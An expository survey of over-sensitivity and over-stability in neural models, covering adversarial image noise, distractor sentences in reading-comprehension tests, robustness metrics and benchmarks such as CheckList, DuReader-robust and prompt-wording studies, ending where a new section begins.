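# Over-sensitivity and over-stability: two opposite failures of neural models

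## Two pairs of inputs and two opposite mistakes

Over-sensitivity and over-stability are two opposite ways a neural model can mishandle a change in its input. A neural model is a program that learns from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph or a question, into an output, such as a label or an answer. An over-sensitive model changes its output even though nothing that matters to the task has changed, while an over-stable model keeps its output even though the correct output has changed. Both failures occur in image and text models, and a model can have both and still score well on an ordinary test.

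Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, compare the two failures in a table using a pair of similar images and a pair of similar sentences. The images show the same thing and look identical to a person because they differ only by faint noise in the pixels, but the model mistakenly treats them as different. The sentences are "Tesla moved to the city of Chicago in 1880" and "Tadakatsu moved to the city of Chicago in 1881". They share seven of their nine words but describe different people in different years, and the model mistakenly treats them as the same.

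The pictures come from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which found that noise of this kind could make an image-recognition network mislabel a picture it had previously got right. In one set of examples, the network labelled every original correctly and every altered copy "ostrich".

The Tadakatsu sentence comes from a test of systems that answer questions about a paragraph of text. One question was "What city did Tesla move to in 1880?", and the answer was Prague. In the slides for a talk of the same title, Jia and Liang show how they replaced Tesla with Tadakatsu and 1880 with 1881, made up the answer "Chicago", and turned the result into a statement, which they added to the paragraph as a distraction. That statement doesn't answer the question about Tesla, so a system that replies "Chicago" has in effect mistaken it for a statement that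 Tesla moved to Chicago in 1880.

### Classifiers, perturbations and the oracle

Here, a model is a function that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The simplest case is a classifier, which returns one label from a fixed list. An image classifier takes in pixel values and computes a score for every label. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the classifier returns the label with the highest probability. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, has 1,000 labels, so a classifier for it computes 1,000 probabilities. The question-answering systems that Jia and Liang tested work similarly, but they assign probabilities to stretches of the paragraph that might contain the answer.

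A perturbation is a change to an input, usually a small one. In an image x, it is a set of numbers Δx added to the pixel values to give x + Δx. In text, it is a swap, insertion or deletion of words or characters. An adversarial example is an input that someone makes or searches for in order to make a model err. Szegedy and colleagues introduced the term for their altered pictures.

Whether a model responds correctly to a perturbation depends on the correct output, which has to be determined independently of the model. Researchers therefore refer to an oracle, written o(x), which gives the correct output for any input x. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) gives a human decision-maker as an example. In practice the oracle is usually several people. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*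 (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) had people label altered images of handwritten digits, and counted a digit as changed only if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. It also allowed the oracle to put an image in a "garbage class", so that scribbling over a digit until it is illegible does not count as turning it into another digit.

We can use the oracle to divide perturbations into two kinds. A meaning-preserving perturbation leaves the correct output unchanged, so that o(x + Δx) = o(x), while a meaning-changing one alters it. Jacobsen and colleagues call these "nuisance" and "semantic" perturbations.

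"Meaning" in this sense is always relative to a task, and it can differ from dictionary meaning. Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, give an example from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The sentence "the weather is great, we should go out and have fun" implies "we should have some outdoor activities". Replacing "great" with "bad" makes the first sentence odd, but the implication still holds because it rests on the second half of that sentence, so the antonym preserves the meaning for this task. A synonym can also change the meaning, as when "competition" replaces "race" in "the whole race of human kind".

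### Why images and text suggested opposite tests

People who study images can make an almost unlimited number of edits that preserve meaning. A picture is a grid of numbers, and a program can change all of them by amounts too small for the eye to detect. In the ostrich examples, the average distortion was about 0.0065, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. Szegedy and colleagues assumed that such a small change cannot alter what kind of object a picture shows. This makes testing easy, because the altered copy keeps the original's label without anyone having to look at it again, and any change in the model's output counts as an error.

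Text has no equivalent of faint noise, because even the smallest edit replaces, adds or removes a visible character or word. The closest analogue would be a paraphrase, as Jia and Liang observed, but programs that paraphrase reliably were hard to build because most edits to a sentence change its meaning, and even changing a name can do so. Jia and Liang therefore used edits that change the meaning and looked for models whose answers failed to reflect the change.

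In text, over-stability is also easier to test for than over-sensitivity. Welbl, Minervini and colleagues (2020), in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension*, point out that a test for over-sensitivity needs synonym dictionaries or machine-made paraphrases, which are incomplete and noisy. A test for over-stability needs only lists of names and words to swap in, which a program can collect from any large body of text. The reverse is true for images. Tramèr and colleagues found it hard to automate the search for small edits that change what a picture shows, and had more success when a person helped make them.

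The table reflects, at least in part, which edits were easy to make in each medium, so it doesn't show that image models are over-sensitive and text models over-stable. Tramèr and colleagues turned a handwritten 3 into a 5 by changing only 20 pixels, and over-stable classifiers still labelled it a 3. In *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models*, Niu and Bansal (2018) tested three dialogue systems with both kinds of edit, and two were vulnerable to both. The noise test assumes that the edit doesn't change what the picture shows. This holds for edits that nobody can see, but the digit example shows that it can fail for edits that change only a few pixels.

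### The four cases

An edit either preserves the meaning or changes it, and the model's output either stays the same or changes. That gives four cases, two of which are failures.

| | Output stays the same | Output changes |
|---|---|---|
| **Meaning stays the same** | Correct | Over-sensitivity |
| **Meaning changes** | Over-stability | Correct, if the new output is the right one |

If x is the original input and x* is the edited one, over-sensitivity means that f(x*) ≠ f(x) while o(x*) = o(x). Over-stability means that f(x*) = f(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x). Tramèr and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both add the condition that the model was right about the original input. Without this condition, a changed output might correct an earlier error.

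A single model can make both mistakes on the same input. Chen and colleagues trained the language model BERT to judge whether two Quora questions are duplicates. It labelled one pair, about the difference between analog and digital systems, a duplicate with a probability of 92.2%. Replacing "digital" with "digitized" in one of the questions changed the label to "non-duplicate", with a probability of 92.3%. Replacing "difference" with "sameness" gave one question the opposite meaning, but the model still labelled the pair a duplicate, and the probability rose to 97.6%.

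The rise in probability also occurs with other pairs. Welbl and colleagues searched specifically for edits that have this effect. They gave their model a passage about Fort Caroline, which the Spanish renamed San Mateo, and asked for the fort's new name. The model answered "San Mateo" with a probability of 0.98. The researchers then replaced the fort's name in the question with Robert Oppenheimer's. The passage cannot answer the altered question, but the model again answered "San Mateo", with a probability of 0.99. A high probability therefore does not guarantee that the model has taken account of the whole question.

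A model's output should change when the meaning of its input changes and stay the same otherwise. A model that gave the same output for every input would never be over-sensitive, but it would be useless. A good result against one failure is therefore not, on its own, evidence about the other.

When meaning and output both change, the new output may still be wrong. For a classifier, we can check the output against the new label, which the oracle supplies. In dialogue, there may be many acceptable replies. Niu and Bansal give the example of "I want some coffee" and "I don't want some coffee". A system that promises to bring coffee in reply to both has clearly ignored the negation, but many replies to the second sentence would be acceptable, so they test only whether the reply differs.

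The same looseness affects a more recent experiment on programming. Ismailov and Asanova (2025), in *Small Edits, Big Consequences*, gave six language models from mid-2025 50 programming problems with key words reversed, such as "max" changed to "min". They ran the resulting programs against the tests for the original problems. A program that still passed had solved the original problem instead of the changed one. When the prompt kept its descriptive function name, only 54% of the programs stopped passing. Even this figure may overstate how often the models followed the change, since a program can also fail the old tests by being wrong about both problems.

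Ismailov and Asanova also deleted words from the prompts step by step, by their account until 90% were gone, and the models still produced passing programs in about 85% of cases. This result is hard to place among the four cases because the paper describes the deletions in one place as harmless noise, which a model should ignore or ask about, and in another as a situation in which the models should fail. Readers who want a helpful guess will count the 85% as a success, while those who want the model to work only from what the prompt states will count it as over-stability. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement because it is about the oracle.

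The four cases apply to a pair of inputs, so how we classify the Tadakatsu error can depend on which pair we compare. The table compares two sentences, but the system receives a question and a whole paragraph, and adding the Tadakatsu sentence to the paragraph does not change the correct answer, Prague. If we compare whole paragraphs, a system that switches to "Chicago" is over-sensitive, because it has changed its output after a meaning-preserving edit. Welbl and colleagues list these added sentences among the meaning-preserving edits, whereas Jia and Liang attribute the resulting errors to over-stability. Both descriptions are accurate for the pair they refer to, but the sentence-level description, over-stability, seems more useful as an explanation because it identifies the name and the date as what the system failed to take into account.

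### Other names for the two failures

Papers use different names for the two failures. Jia and Liang call them "oversensitivity" and "overstability". Niu and Bansal hyphenate both terms and call the edits that test for them "Should-Not-Change" and "Should-Change", respectively. Researchers working on images usually write about sensitivity and invariance. Jacobsen and colleagues describe networks as "too sensitive" to irrelevant changes and "too invariant" to relevant ones, and Tramèr and colleagues distinguish "sensitivity-based" from "invariance-based" adversarial examples. Welbl and colleagues call over-stability "undersensitivity".

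Chen and colleagues proposed calling adversarial examples "fickle" when they exploit over-sensitivity and "obstinate" when they exploit over-stability, to avoid the confusion that the older names cause. A good model needs some sensitivity and some invariance, so neither word shows by itself that something has gone wrong, and it is easy to attach one to the wrong failure. Chen and colleagues' own introduction makes this mistake when it describes synonym attacks, which expose fickleness, as exploiting a model's tendency to be invariant.

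Chen and colleagues note that earlier research on the robustness of language models concentrated on fickle examples. So when a paper calls a model "robust", it may have shown only that the model ignores harmless edits.

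## How the two failures are defined, told apart and measured

A good result on one failure is no evidence about the other, so a useful test has to measure both. The same wrong answer can count as either failure, as the Tadakatsu error did, so the test's designers also have to decide beforehand which edits to allow and which original to compare each edited input with.

### The definitions and the limit on the edit

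In the notation of the four cases, over-sensitivity means that f(x*) ≠ f(x) while o(x*) = o(x), and over-stability means that f(x*) = f(x) while o(x*) ≠ o(x). The model was right about the original x, so it is wrong about x* either way.

Tramèr and colleagues also consider only edits no larger than a chosen limit ε. They measure an edit's size with a norm, written ‖x* − x‖, which reduces all the pixel changes to a single number, such as the number of pixels that differ or the largest change to any one pixel.

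For over-sensitivity, the limit replaces the oracle, because researchers assume that every edit within ε preserves the label. Over-stability needs the limit to exclude ordinary errors. Suppose the model correctly reads x, an image of an 8. Without a limit, x* could be an unedited 3 from the test set that the model misreads as an 8. The model would give both images the same label and people would not, so the pair would fit the definition. Almost any misclassified image would then count as over-stability. With the limit, the two images have to be close together, so an error shows that the model missed a small difference that people notice.

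Jacobsen and colleagues set no such limit, but their definition lets a researcher require more than a matching label. The model may have to produce the same scores for every label, or even the same internal values at some layer, for both x and x*. Identical values at a layer guarantee identical scores, and identical scores guarantee the same label, but the reverse does not hold. An ordinary misread 3 will hardly ever have exactly the same scores as a particular 8, so this requirement also excludes the trivial cases. Tramèr and colleagues need the limit because they look only at the final label.

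Text has no generally accepted norm of this kind. Testers usually restrict the type of edit instead, for instance to one swapped name or one reversed word. This limit is cruder because changing one word may or may not change a question's meaning.

### One wrong answer, two reference inputs

If a model reads a handwritten digit as an 8 but people read it as a 3, the model has made an error. Jacobsen and colleagues point out that we can classify the error as over-sensitivity or over-stability only after we choose a reference input, the original with which we compare the digit.

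| Reference input | People's label, reference → digit | Model's label, reference → digit | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 3 that the model reads correctly | 3 → 3 | 3 → 8 | Over-sensitivity |
| An 8 that the model reads correctly | 8 → 3 | 8 → 8 | Over-stability |

The digit and the model's answer are the same in both rows. The answer has changed from the one for the 3 because of a difference that doesn't matter, and it has stayed the same as the one for the 8 despite a difference that does. In symbols, x* = x₁ + Δx₁ = x₂ + Δx₂, where x₁ is the 3, x₂ is the 8, and Δx₁ and Δx₂ are different edits.

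We therefore cannot classify a model's errors as over-sensitivity or over-stability from a list of the errors alone. We need pairs of inputs, and we need to know which input in each pair came first. Limiting the size of the edit settles some cases. If the misread digit differs from the correctly read 3 by 10 pixels and from the nearest correctly read 8 by 60, a limit of 20 pixels leaves only over-sensitivity. If the limit is 60 or more, both descriptions apply. In practice, the person who builds the test chooses the starting input and the edit, and that choice determines which failure the test measures.

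### Two rates that mean little alone

The over-sensitivity rate, s, is the fraction of meaning-preserving pairs on which the output changes. The over-stability rate, t, is the fraction of meaning-changing pairs on which the output stays the same.

Suppose a test has 100 meaning-preserving pairs and 100 meaning-changing pairs, and every question has the same four possible answers. One model always answers A, so it makes no errors on the meaning-preserving pairs and fails on all 100 meaning-changing ones. Another model picks one of the four answers at random each time, so it has a one-in-four chance of repeating its original answer. On average, it changes its answer on 75 of the meaning-preserving pairs and keeps it on 25 of the meaning-changing ones. The table adds an invented model that uses its input.

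| Model | Over-sensitivity rate (s) | Over-stability rate (t) | 1 − s − t |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers A | 0% | 100% | 0 |
| Guesses at random | 75% | 25% | 0 |
| Reads the question, with some errors | 10% | 20% | 0.70 |

Each of the two useless models looks useful on at least one rate. A paper that reported only over-sensitivity would rank the model that always answers A above the one that reads the question. The last column, 1 − s − t, corrects this. If a model is equally likely to change its output after both kinds of edit, with probability p, then s = p and t = 1 − p, so 1 − s − t is zero whatever p is. It equals (1 − t) − s, how often the output changes when it should minus how often it changes when it shouldn't. Statisticians use this measure for medical tests and call it Youden's index.

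The raw rates also depend on the number of possible answers. A random guesser with two options scores 50% on both rates, but with 100 options its over-stability rate falls to 1%, which looks excellent. Free text is an extreme case. A chatbot rarely words two replies identically, so it will seem to respond to almost every edit unless someone compares the replies' meanings.

The combined figure can't replace the two rates, because a model with rates of 5% and 25% gets the same 0.70 as one with 25% and 5%, and the two could suit very different jobs. Another complication is that the rates count only pairs whose original the model got right, so different models are measured on different pairs. A weak model's rates come only from the original questions it could answer.

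### Tests that combine both kinds of edit

Ribeiro and colleagues built both kinds of edit into CheckList (2020), a method for testing the behaviour of language models. In an invariance test, a small edit should leave the output unchanged. In a directional test, the edit should move the output in a direction the tester specifies in advance. For a program that scores hotel reviews, an invariance test might replace one city's name with another's, and a directional test might add a complaint and require a lower score. The directional test is stricter than the over-stability rate because the program fails if the score rises after the complaint, as well as if it stays the same.

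*SCORE* (2026) describes a similar test of a system that retrieves documents about hazards and writes answers from them. Testers paraphrase a question and check that the answer keeps its meaning. They then change the type of hazard or the place, and expect the system to retrieve different documents and change its answer to match.

Gardner and colleagues proposed contrast sets in the same year as CheckList. People who know a dataset well make small edits by hand to one of its test questions, usually changing the correct answer. The original and its edited versions form one set, and the consistency score is the share of sets in which the model gets every member right. A model that always gives the same answer fails any set whose members have different correct answers, and a model that guesses at random among four options gets a set of three right once in 64 tries on average.

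The consistency score avoids the main weakness of the separate rates, but it doesn't show which failure made the model get a set wrong. It also falls as sets get larger. If a model is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets every item right in 81% of sets of two but only 59% of sets of five. According to *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026), CheckList and contrast sets show that changing a single token (a word or part of a word) can sharply reduce a model's accuracy.

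### DuReader-robust

Tang, Li and colleagues (2020) made *DuReader_robust*, a Chinese test set with a separate part for each failure. They argued that the altered questions and passages in earlier tests were unnatural and rare in real use. So they took questions that people had typed into the Baidu search engine and passages from the search results, and had crowd workers mark the answers.

The over-sensitivity part has about 1,200 items. For each question in an ordinary test set, the researchers retrieved paraphrases, had crowd workers remove the false ones, and kept the passage and answer unchanged. One passage explains that opaque amber costs two to four times as much as clear amber. BERT correctly answered "opaque amber" when asked which of the two is more expensive, but answered "clear amber" when asked which has the higher price, with the two kinds named in the opposite order.

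The over-stability part has about 800 items, each designed to mislead a model. A program looked for passages with several names, dates or numbers of the same type as the answer. Language experts then wrote a new question sharing many words with a part of the passage that does not contain the answer. In one passage, people used to think that a material for wrapping rice dumplings came from hemp, but it actually comes from a palm tree. When asked where the material comes from, BERT answered "hemp".

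The researchers tested three language models. The first three columns below show the share of answers that exactly match the reference answer, and the last shows the share of paraphrases that changed the model's answer.

| Model | Ordinary test | Over-sensitivity part | Over-stability part | Answers changed by a paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (base) | 67.7% | 53.3% | 16.8% | 22.7% |
| ERNIE 1.0 (base) | 66.7% | 58.1% | 17.3% | 19.9% |
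| RoBERTa (large) | 71.2% | 55.2% | 28.2% | 16.4% |

People scored 78.0% on the ordinary test. On the whole challenge set, which also includes questions from unfamiliar subjects, they scored 72.0%, while the best model scored 45.0%.

The researchers kept an over-stability item only if a system built on ERNIE or RoBERTa failed on it. They applied a similar filter to only half of the over-sensitivity items and took the other half without looking at any model's answers. The over-stability part is therefore harder by design, so the table does not show that these models are far more over-stable than over-sensitive. Because of the filtering, the figures in the last column also do not estimate how often a paraphrase would change these models' answers in ordinary use.

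The table also gives no over-stability rate in the sense defined above, because it shows how often a model was wrong about the new question but not how often it repeated its answer to the old one. Tang and colleagues define over-stability as answering wrongly because of a trap that shares many words with the question. *An Understanding-Oriented Robust Machine Reading Comprehension Model* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the same test set but defines over-stability as a prediction's failure to change when the input does. Its example is a pair of questions that differ by one Chinese character and mean completely different things.

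The trends within each part are more informative than the totals. The models changed their answers more often when a paraphrase changed more words, and they scored lower when a trap shared more words with the question. We would expect both patterns from models that rely heavily on matching words.

### Scores for recent models

In *A Framework for Context Enrichment and Selective Robustness in LLM Social Agents*, Greiche, Rabbany and Puelma Touzel (2026) adapted CheckList's two tests to language models that play people in social simulations. They had two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra, each play a manager at Hospital A who must transfer a batch of emergency supplies to Hospital B or keep it. Hospital B's manager faces the same choice. The payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, in which each hospital gains more by keeping its batch whatever the other does, but both are better off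 if both transfer than if both keep.

The meaning-preserving edits presented the same facts as ordinary prose, bullet points, a table or reworded prose. The meaning-changing edit replaced a shared regional supply arrangement with separate local ones, and the researchers predicted beforehand that the models would transfer more often under the regional arrangement. They took the probability of "transfer" from each model and computed two numbers. The first, which should be low, is the average difference in that probability between the ordinary prose and the other three formats. The second, which should be high, is the probability under the regional arrangement minus the probability under the local one. They repeated this with five versions of the background information. All figures are in percentage points.

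| Background in the prompt | Sol: effect of format | Sol: effect of arrangement | Terra: effect of format | Terra: effect of arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | 33.9 | 19.8 | 38.6 |
| Unrelated office details | 14.2 | 6.7 | 15.4 | 23.7 |
| General facts about the manager's job | 27.9 | 51.1 | 30.6 | −2.1 |
| How the arrangement applies to the decision | 3.7 | 85.9 | 13.2 | 57.2 |
| The same, stated as a duty | 3.9 | 92.0 | 15.0 | 77.1 |

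When the prompt had no background, its format affected Sol's choice as much as the facts did. Adding unrelated office details more than halved the effect of format, which would have counted as an improvement on a test for over-sensitivity alone. But Sol also nearly stopped responding to the arrangement, so its behaviour had moved closer to that of the model that always answers A.

Terra made one large error that doesn't show in its averages. When the prompt stated the manager's duty under the local arrangement, Terra's probability of transferring was at most 0.9% in three of the formats but 89.9% in the reworded prose.

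This was a pilot study with one scenario and two models from the same family, and no independent raters checked that the four formats mean the same thing. It also has no oracle in the strict sense, because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect but nobody knows how large it should be. They note that a model could overreact compared with people. The prompts that worked best also described the arrangement in the most detail, so they may have helped simply by drawing attention to it.

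Embedding models need a different test. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, and a search engine can find related texts by comparing their lists. Almost any edit changes the numbers at least slightly, so a test can't just check whether the output changed. It has to check whether an edit that preserves the meaning changes the numbers less than one that alters it.

*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) tested five embedding models for both failures, using academic papers, legislation and news articles. Each document was altered in three ways that preserve its meaning, such as adding typos or swapping synonyms, and in three ways that change it, such as negating statements or altering facts. To pass, a model had to rate the versions that kept the meaning as most similar to the original, a summary as less similar, and the versions that changed the meaning as least similar.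 OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small passed on 1.1% of the documents. The best model, Google's gemini-embedding-001, passed on 31.9%, slightly less than the 33.3% for a simple method that compares texts character by character.

These scores cover both failures but do not separate them, because a model can fail by reacting too strongly to typos or too weakly to negation. The required order is also debatable. A long article with one negated sentence keeps nearly all of the original, while a summary omits most of it, so a reader could reasonably judge the negated article closer to the original. Some of the very low scores may reflect this requirement more than errors about meaning.

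A simpler design uses triplets. The tester gives the model a text, a version with the same meaning and a "foil" with a different meaning, then counts how often the model rates the version with the same meaning as more similar to the text. *ALEE* (2026) uses this measure across languages and gives 0.5 as the score for random choices. In *Sentence Smith* (2025), negations and antonyms misled embedding models most often, and a few models performed below chance when the foil reversed the meaning, choosing correctly 40% of the time or less.

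### Edits that don't do what they claim

All these figures depend on each edit having its intended effect on the correct answer. A model that responds properly looks over-sensitive if a supposed paraphrase changes the correct answer, and a model that properly ignores an edit looks over-stable if the edit was meant to change the answer but didn't. For this reason, Tramèr and colleagues had people relabel the altered digits.

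For text, *Brittlebench* (2026) counts an edit as meaning-preserving if it neither changes the expected answer nor removes information needed to find it. For each benchmark, three expert annotators checked 35 samples of each of the riskier edits, which included typos and deleted words.

Other researchers use a second language model to check the rewording. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) had one model reword problems and another decide whether a reader who had never seen the original would reach the same answer. This check should accept changing "30 minutes" to "half an hour" but reject changing "8 days" to "72 hours".

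The paper's opening example shows why such checks need to be verified. The original problem gives the thickness of some books on a shelf and asks for the total. The rewording turns its statements into questions, such as how much less thick the third book is than the second. The model Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, and the researchers counted this as an error. The paper prints only parts of the rewording, and these contain none of the measurements. If the full version also left them out, Phi-4 was right and the checking model was wrong.

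Edits meant to change meaning can also fail. Ismailov and Asanova applied up to ten successive word reversals to each programming problem, but a later reversal sometimes undid an earlier one. They stopped a sequence when it produced a description they had already used.

### Random variation and the need for a baseline

Many language models generate their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Suppose a model gives its usual answer 90% of the time and a second answer 10% of the time. Two runs on that prompt will disagree in 18% of cases (0.9 × 0.1, doubled because either run can produce the second answer). A researcher who runs each version of a prompt once would therefore report an over-sensitivity rate of 18%, even if the edits had no effect. On meaning-changing pairs, the same randomness would lower the measured over-stability rate from 100% to 82%, so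 the model would seem slightly responsive to edits that don't affect it.

Thakur and colleagues dealt with this by setting the temperature, which controls the randomness, to zero. Greiche and colleagues averaged ten runs of every prompt. A third option is to run the unchanged prompt several times and see how much the answers vary, as Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) did in part of *Compared to What?*.

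Their main point is that we can learn little from a change in output after an edit unless we know how often other edits would have changed it. They gave the model DeepSeek-R1 919 medical exam questions and swapped the patient's gender in each. The answer changed in 14.9% of cases, but it also changed in 14.1% of cases when they only paraphrased one sentence, and the difference was not statistically significant. The first figure alone is therefore not enough to show that the model is sensitive to gender. The same reasoning is behind 1 − s − t, which also subtracts the effect of harmless edits from the effect of the edits under study.

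For a fair comparison, the paraphrase should change about as much text as the edit it is used to check. Yang and colleagues tried to keep the percentages of tokens changed by the two within half a percentage point of each other. They used this method to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that patients' gender and writing style influenced medical language models, and only 5 of 120 tests were still significant. But they still found a clear gender bias in a task where models guess people's occupations from their biographies.

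They also criticise the flip rate, the share of pairs on which the answer changes, for discarding information. If the probability of "yes" falls from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still "yes", so the flip rate misses the change. They prefer to compare the full set of probabilities before and after the edit, for example with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each set lies from the average of the two. It ranges from 0, when the sets are identical, to 1. In their tests, measures of this kind detected effects much more reliably than the flip rate.

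### Changes to another wrong answer

Researchers also differ over which changes to count. For example, a model might be tested on 100 harmless edits to questions with one correct answer. It might be right both before and after the edit on 70 of them, go from right to wrong on 8, go from wrong to right on 6, give the same wrong answer twice on 9, and go from one wrong answer to another on 7. Its accuracy would fall only from 78% to 76%. A researcher who counts changes from right to wrong would report 8%, or about 10% if only the questions the model first got right are included, while one who counts every changed answer would report 21%.

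All of these figures appear in the literature in some form, often under similar names. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) tests models on 677 pairs of school mathematics problems that differ in the characters' names or the format of the numbers, and counts a "flip" only if a right answer becomes wrong. Thakur and colleagues report changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right separately, while Yang and colleagues count every change. Counting only changes from right to wrong fits the formal definition of over-sensitivity, but it misses changes from one wrong answer to another.

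When an edit changes the meaning, the opposite error is possible, because a model can get credit for a new answer that is also wrong. The programming test by Ismailov and Asanova has this weakness, since the models failed on roughly 8–15% of the problems even before any edit.

### Is prompt sensitivity an artefact of scoring?

A test can also register a change when the model has only expressed the same answer differently. For example, if one prompt labels the options with letters and another with numbers, a scoring program that searches the reply for a fixed pattern can miss a correct answer. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued that much of the reported sensitivity of language models to prompt wording comes from such scoring methods.

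Researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 prompt templates for each. The templates varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The researchers first scored the results with conventional methods, such as extracting the answer by fixed rules or comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each option. They then had another language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer.

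On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma 2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With a language-model judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The judge also made the ranking of the four open models more consistent, raising the average correlation between templates from 0.30 to 0.92. The two methods gave similar results on a set of mathematics problems, where the conventional program could recognise equivalent expressions. This suggests that the variation under conventional scoring came from crude answer matching, and that a good program can be as reliable as a language-model judge.

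Hua and colleagues also had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The people largely agreed with the judge, but their marks only partly support the claim that templates hardly matter. Overall, 73% of the questions got the same verdict under every template, and the rest were marked right under some templates and wrong under others. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the figure was 48%. Average accuracy can stay steady despite such changes because gains and losses can cancel out. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, for example, barely moved, yet the verdict on 7 of the 50 sampled questions depended on the template. The study therefore makes a good case that accuracy and rankings are more stable than earlier work implied, but not that individual answers are.

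Thakur and colleagues found large changes in individual answers even with a language model as judge. They reworded the problems themselves, which Hua and colleagues had not done, and tested eight open models on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks, with about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of a set of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in both the original and every rewording. For 45.9% of problems, averaged over all models and benchmarks, the model answered the original correctly but at least one rewording incorrectly.

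These numbers are not over-sensitivity rates, because a single failure in some 20 attempts counts against a problem. A model with an independent 5% chance of failing each rewording would still fail at least once on 64% of the problems it had first solved. The average also fell from 45.9% to as low as 34.0% when the researchers used different models to write, check and judge the rewordings, although the ranking of the tested models hardly changed. The researchers did not compare the results with human judgement.

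Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain. This is partly a result of how the study counts gains and losses, since a model that already solves 95% of the problems can gain only on the remaining 5% but can lose on any of the 95%.

The two studies are compatible, since one mostly concerns averages over a benchmark and the other concerns the worst result for each problem. Neither establishes how far we can trust the judge. Hua and colleagues got almost the same results with a second judge on ARC-Challenge, but a judge also works from a prompt, and its verdicts may depend on the prompt's wording. *JudgeSense* (2026) argues that researchers should measure this dependence for each judge with a fixed set of paraphrases instead of assuming that switching to a judge has no drawbacks.

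## Over-sensitivity: when harmless changes alter the output

Researchers have explained over-sensitivity more fully for images than for text. One explanation is based on how a network adds up its inputs, and another on the patterns it learns from its training images. Neither applies straightforwardly to language models.

### How the noise was found

Szegedy and colleagues designed the noise in the "ostrich" pictures rather than drawing it at random. They chose a wrong label l in advance and looked for the smallest change r to the image x that would make the network f return l. That is, they tried to minimise the length ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel value of x + r between 0 and 1.

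This problem is too hard to solve exactly for a neural network, so they instead minimised the sum c‖r‖ + loss(x + r, l). The loss falls as the network's probability for label l rises, so the sum is small when the noise is faint and makes label l likely. The constant c sets how much the size of the noise counts relative to the loss, and they searched for a value that kept the noise faint while still producing the wrong label.

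The search worked on every image they tried, whereas random noise had much less effect. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise found by the search reduced one small network's accuracy to zero with an average size of only 0.058. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in the same network. Even random noise of size 1, which made the digits hard to read, left 51% of them correctly classified.

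Noise made for one network also caused errors in others. Szegedy and colleagues altered digits to mislead a network with 200 units in each hidden layer, and a network with 100 units in each layer misclassified 20.3% of them. Some of the altered digits also misled networks trained on a completely separate set of images. A good explanation therefore has to cover both why harmful noise is very hard to find by chance and why different networks are vulnerable to the same noise.

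### Small changes that add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that deep networks are over-sensitive because their behavior is largely linear. Early explanations had attributed the problem to extreme non-linearity. Their argument starts with a linear model, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score, w·x. Adding noise η to the input changes the score by w·η.

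Suppose no input value may change by more than ε. The score rises most when the noise η adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from every input with a negative weight, so η = ε·sign(w). Each of these changes raises the score. If there are n inputs and the average absolute weight is m, the total increase is ε·m·n.

A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so n = 150,528. Take m = 0.01 and ε = 1/255, the smallest step that an ordinary 8-bit image can record. The shift is then

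(1/255) × 0.01 × 150,528 ≈ 5.9.

If the score is the logarithm of the odds that a picture shows a cat, a shift of 5.9 can raise the probability of "cat" from 5% to 95%, although no value in the picture has changed by more than one step. Random noise does little harm because the signs of its changes are random, so most of the contributions cancel. If all the weights had the same size, the typical shift from random noise would be ε·m·√n, or about 0.015, almost 400 times smaller.

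The sum above is for weights that stay the same size as the number of inputs grows. In practice, networks with more inputs often start training with smaller weights, which keeps their scores in a similar range. If m shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, the shift grows more slowly, with √n instead of n, but it is still large for a large image.

Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear, from parts that behave almost linearly because such networks are easier to train. Near a given image, the gradient can therefore replace the weights of a linear model. The gradient lists how much the loss would change if each pixel value changed slightly. The resulting attack, the fast gradient sign method, sets η = ε·sign(∇ₓJ), where J is the loss for the correct label. It needs only one gradient calculation, whereas Szegedy and colleagues' method needed a long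 search.

With ε = 0.25, the method made one type of deep network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in the wrong answers. Noise of this size is visible, but the digits are nearly pure black and white, so people can still read them easily. A linear classifier that told 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate misclassified 99% of the altered digits. In Goodfellow and colleagues' example with a photograph, ε = 0.007 was enough to change the label.

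The success of such a crude method is good evidence for the linear account. If the harmful inputs lay in small, irregular pockets, a single step in a direction calculated at the original image would rarely land in one. Goodfellow and colleagues also claimed to explain why noise transfers between networks, but their argument is weaker here. The sum works for any weights, including random ones, so it doesn't explain why separately trained networks should have similar weights.

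### Patterns that people don't see

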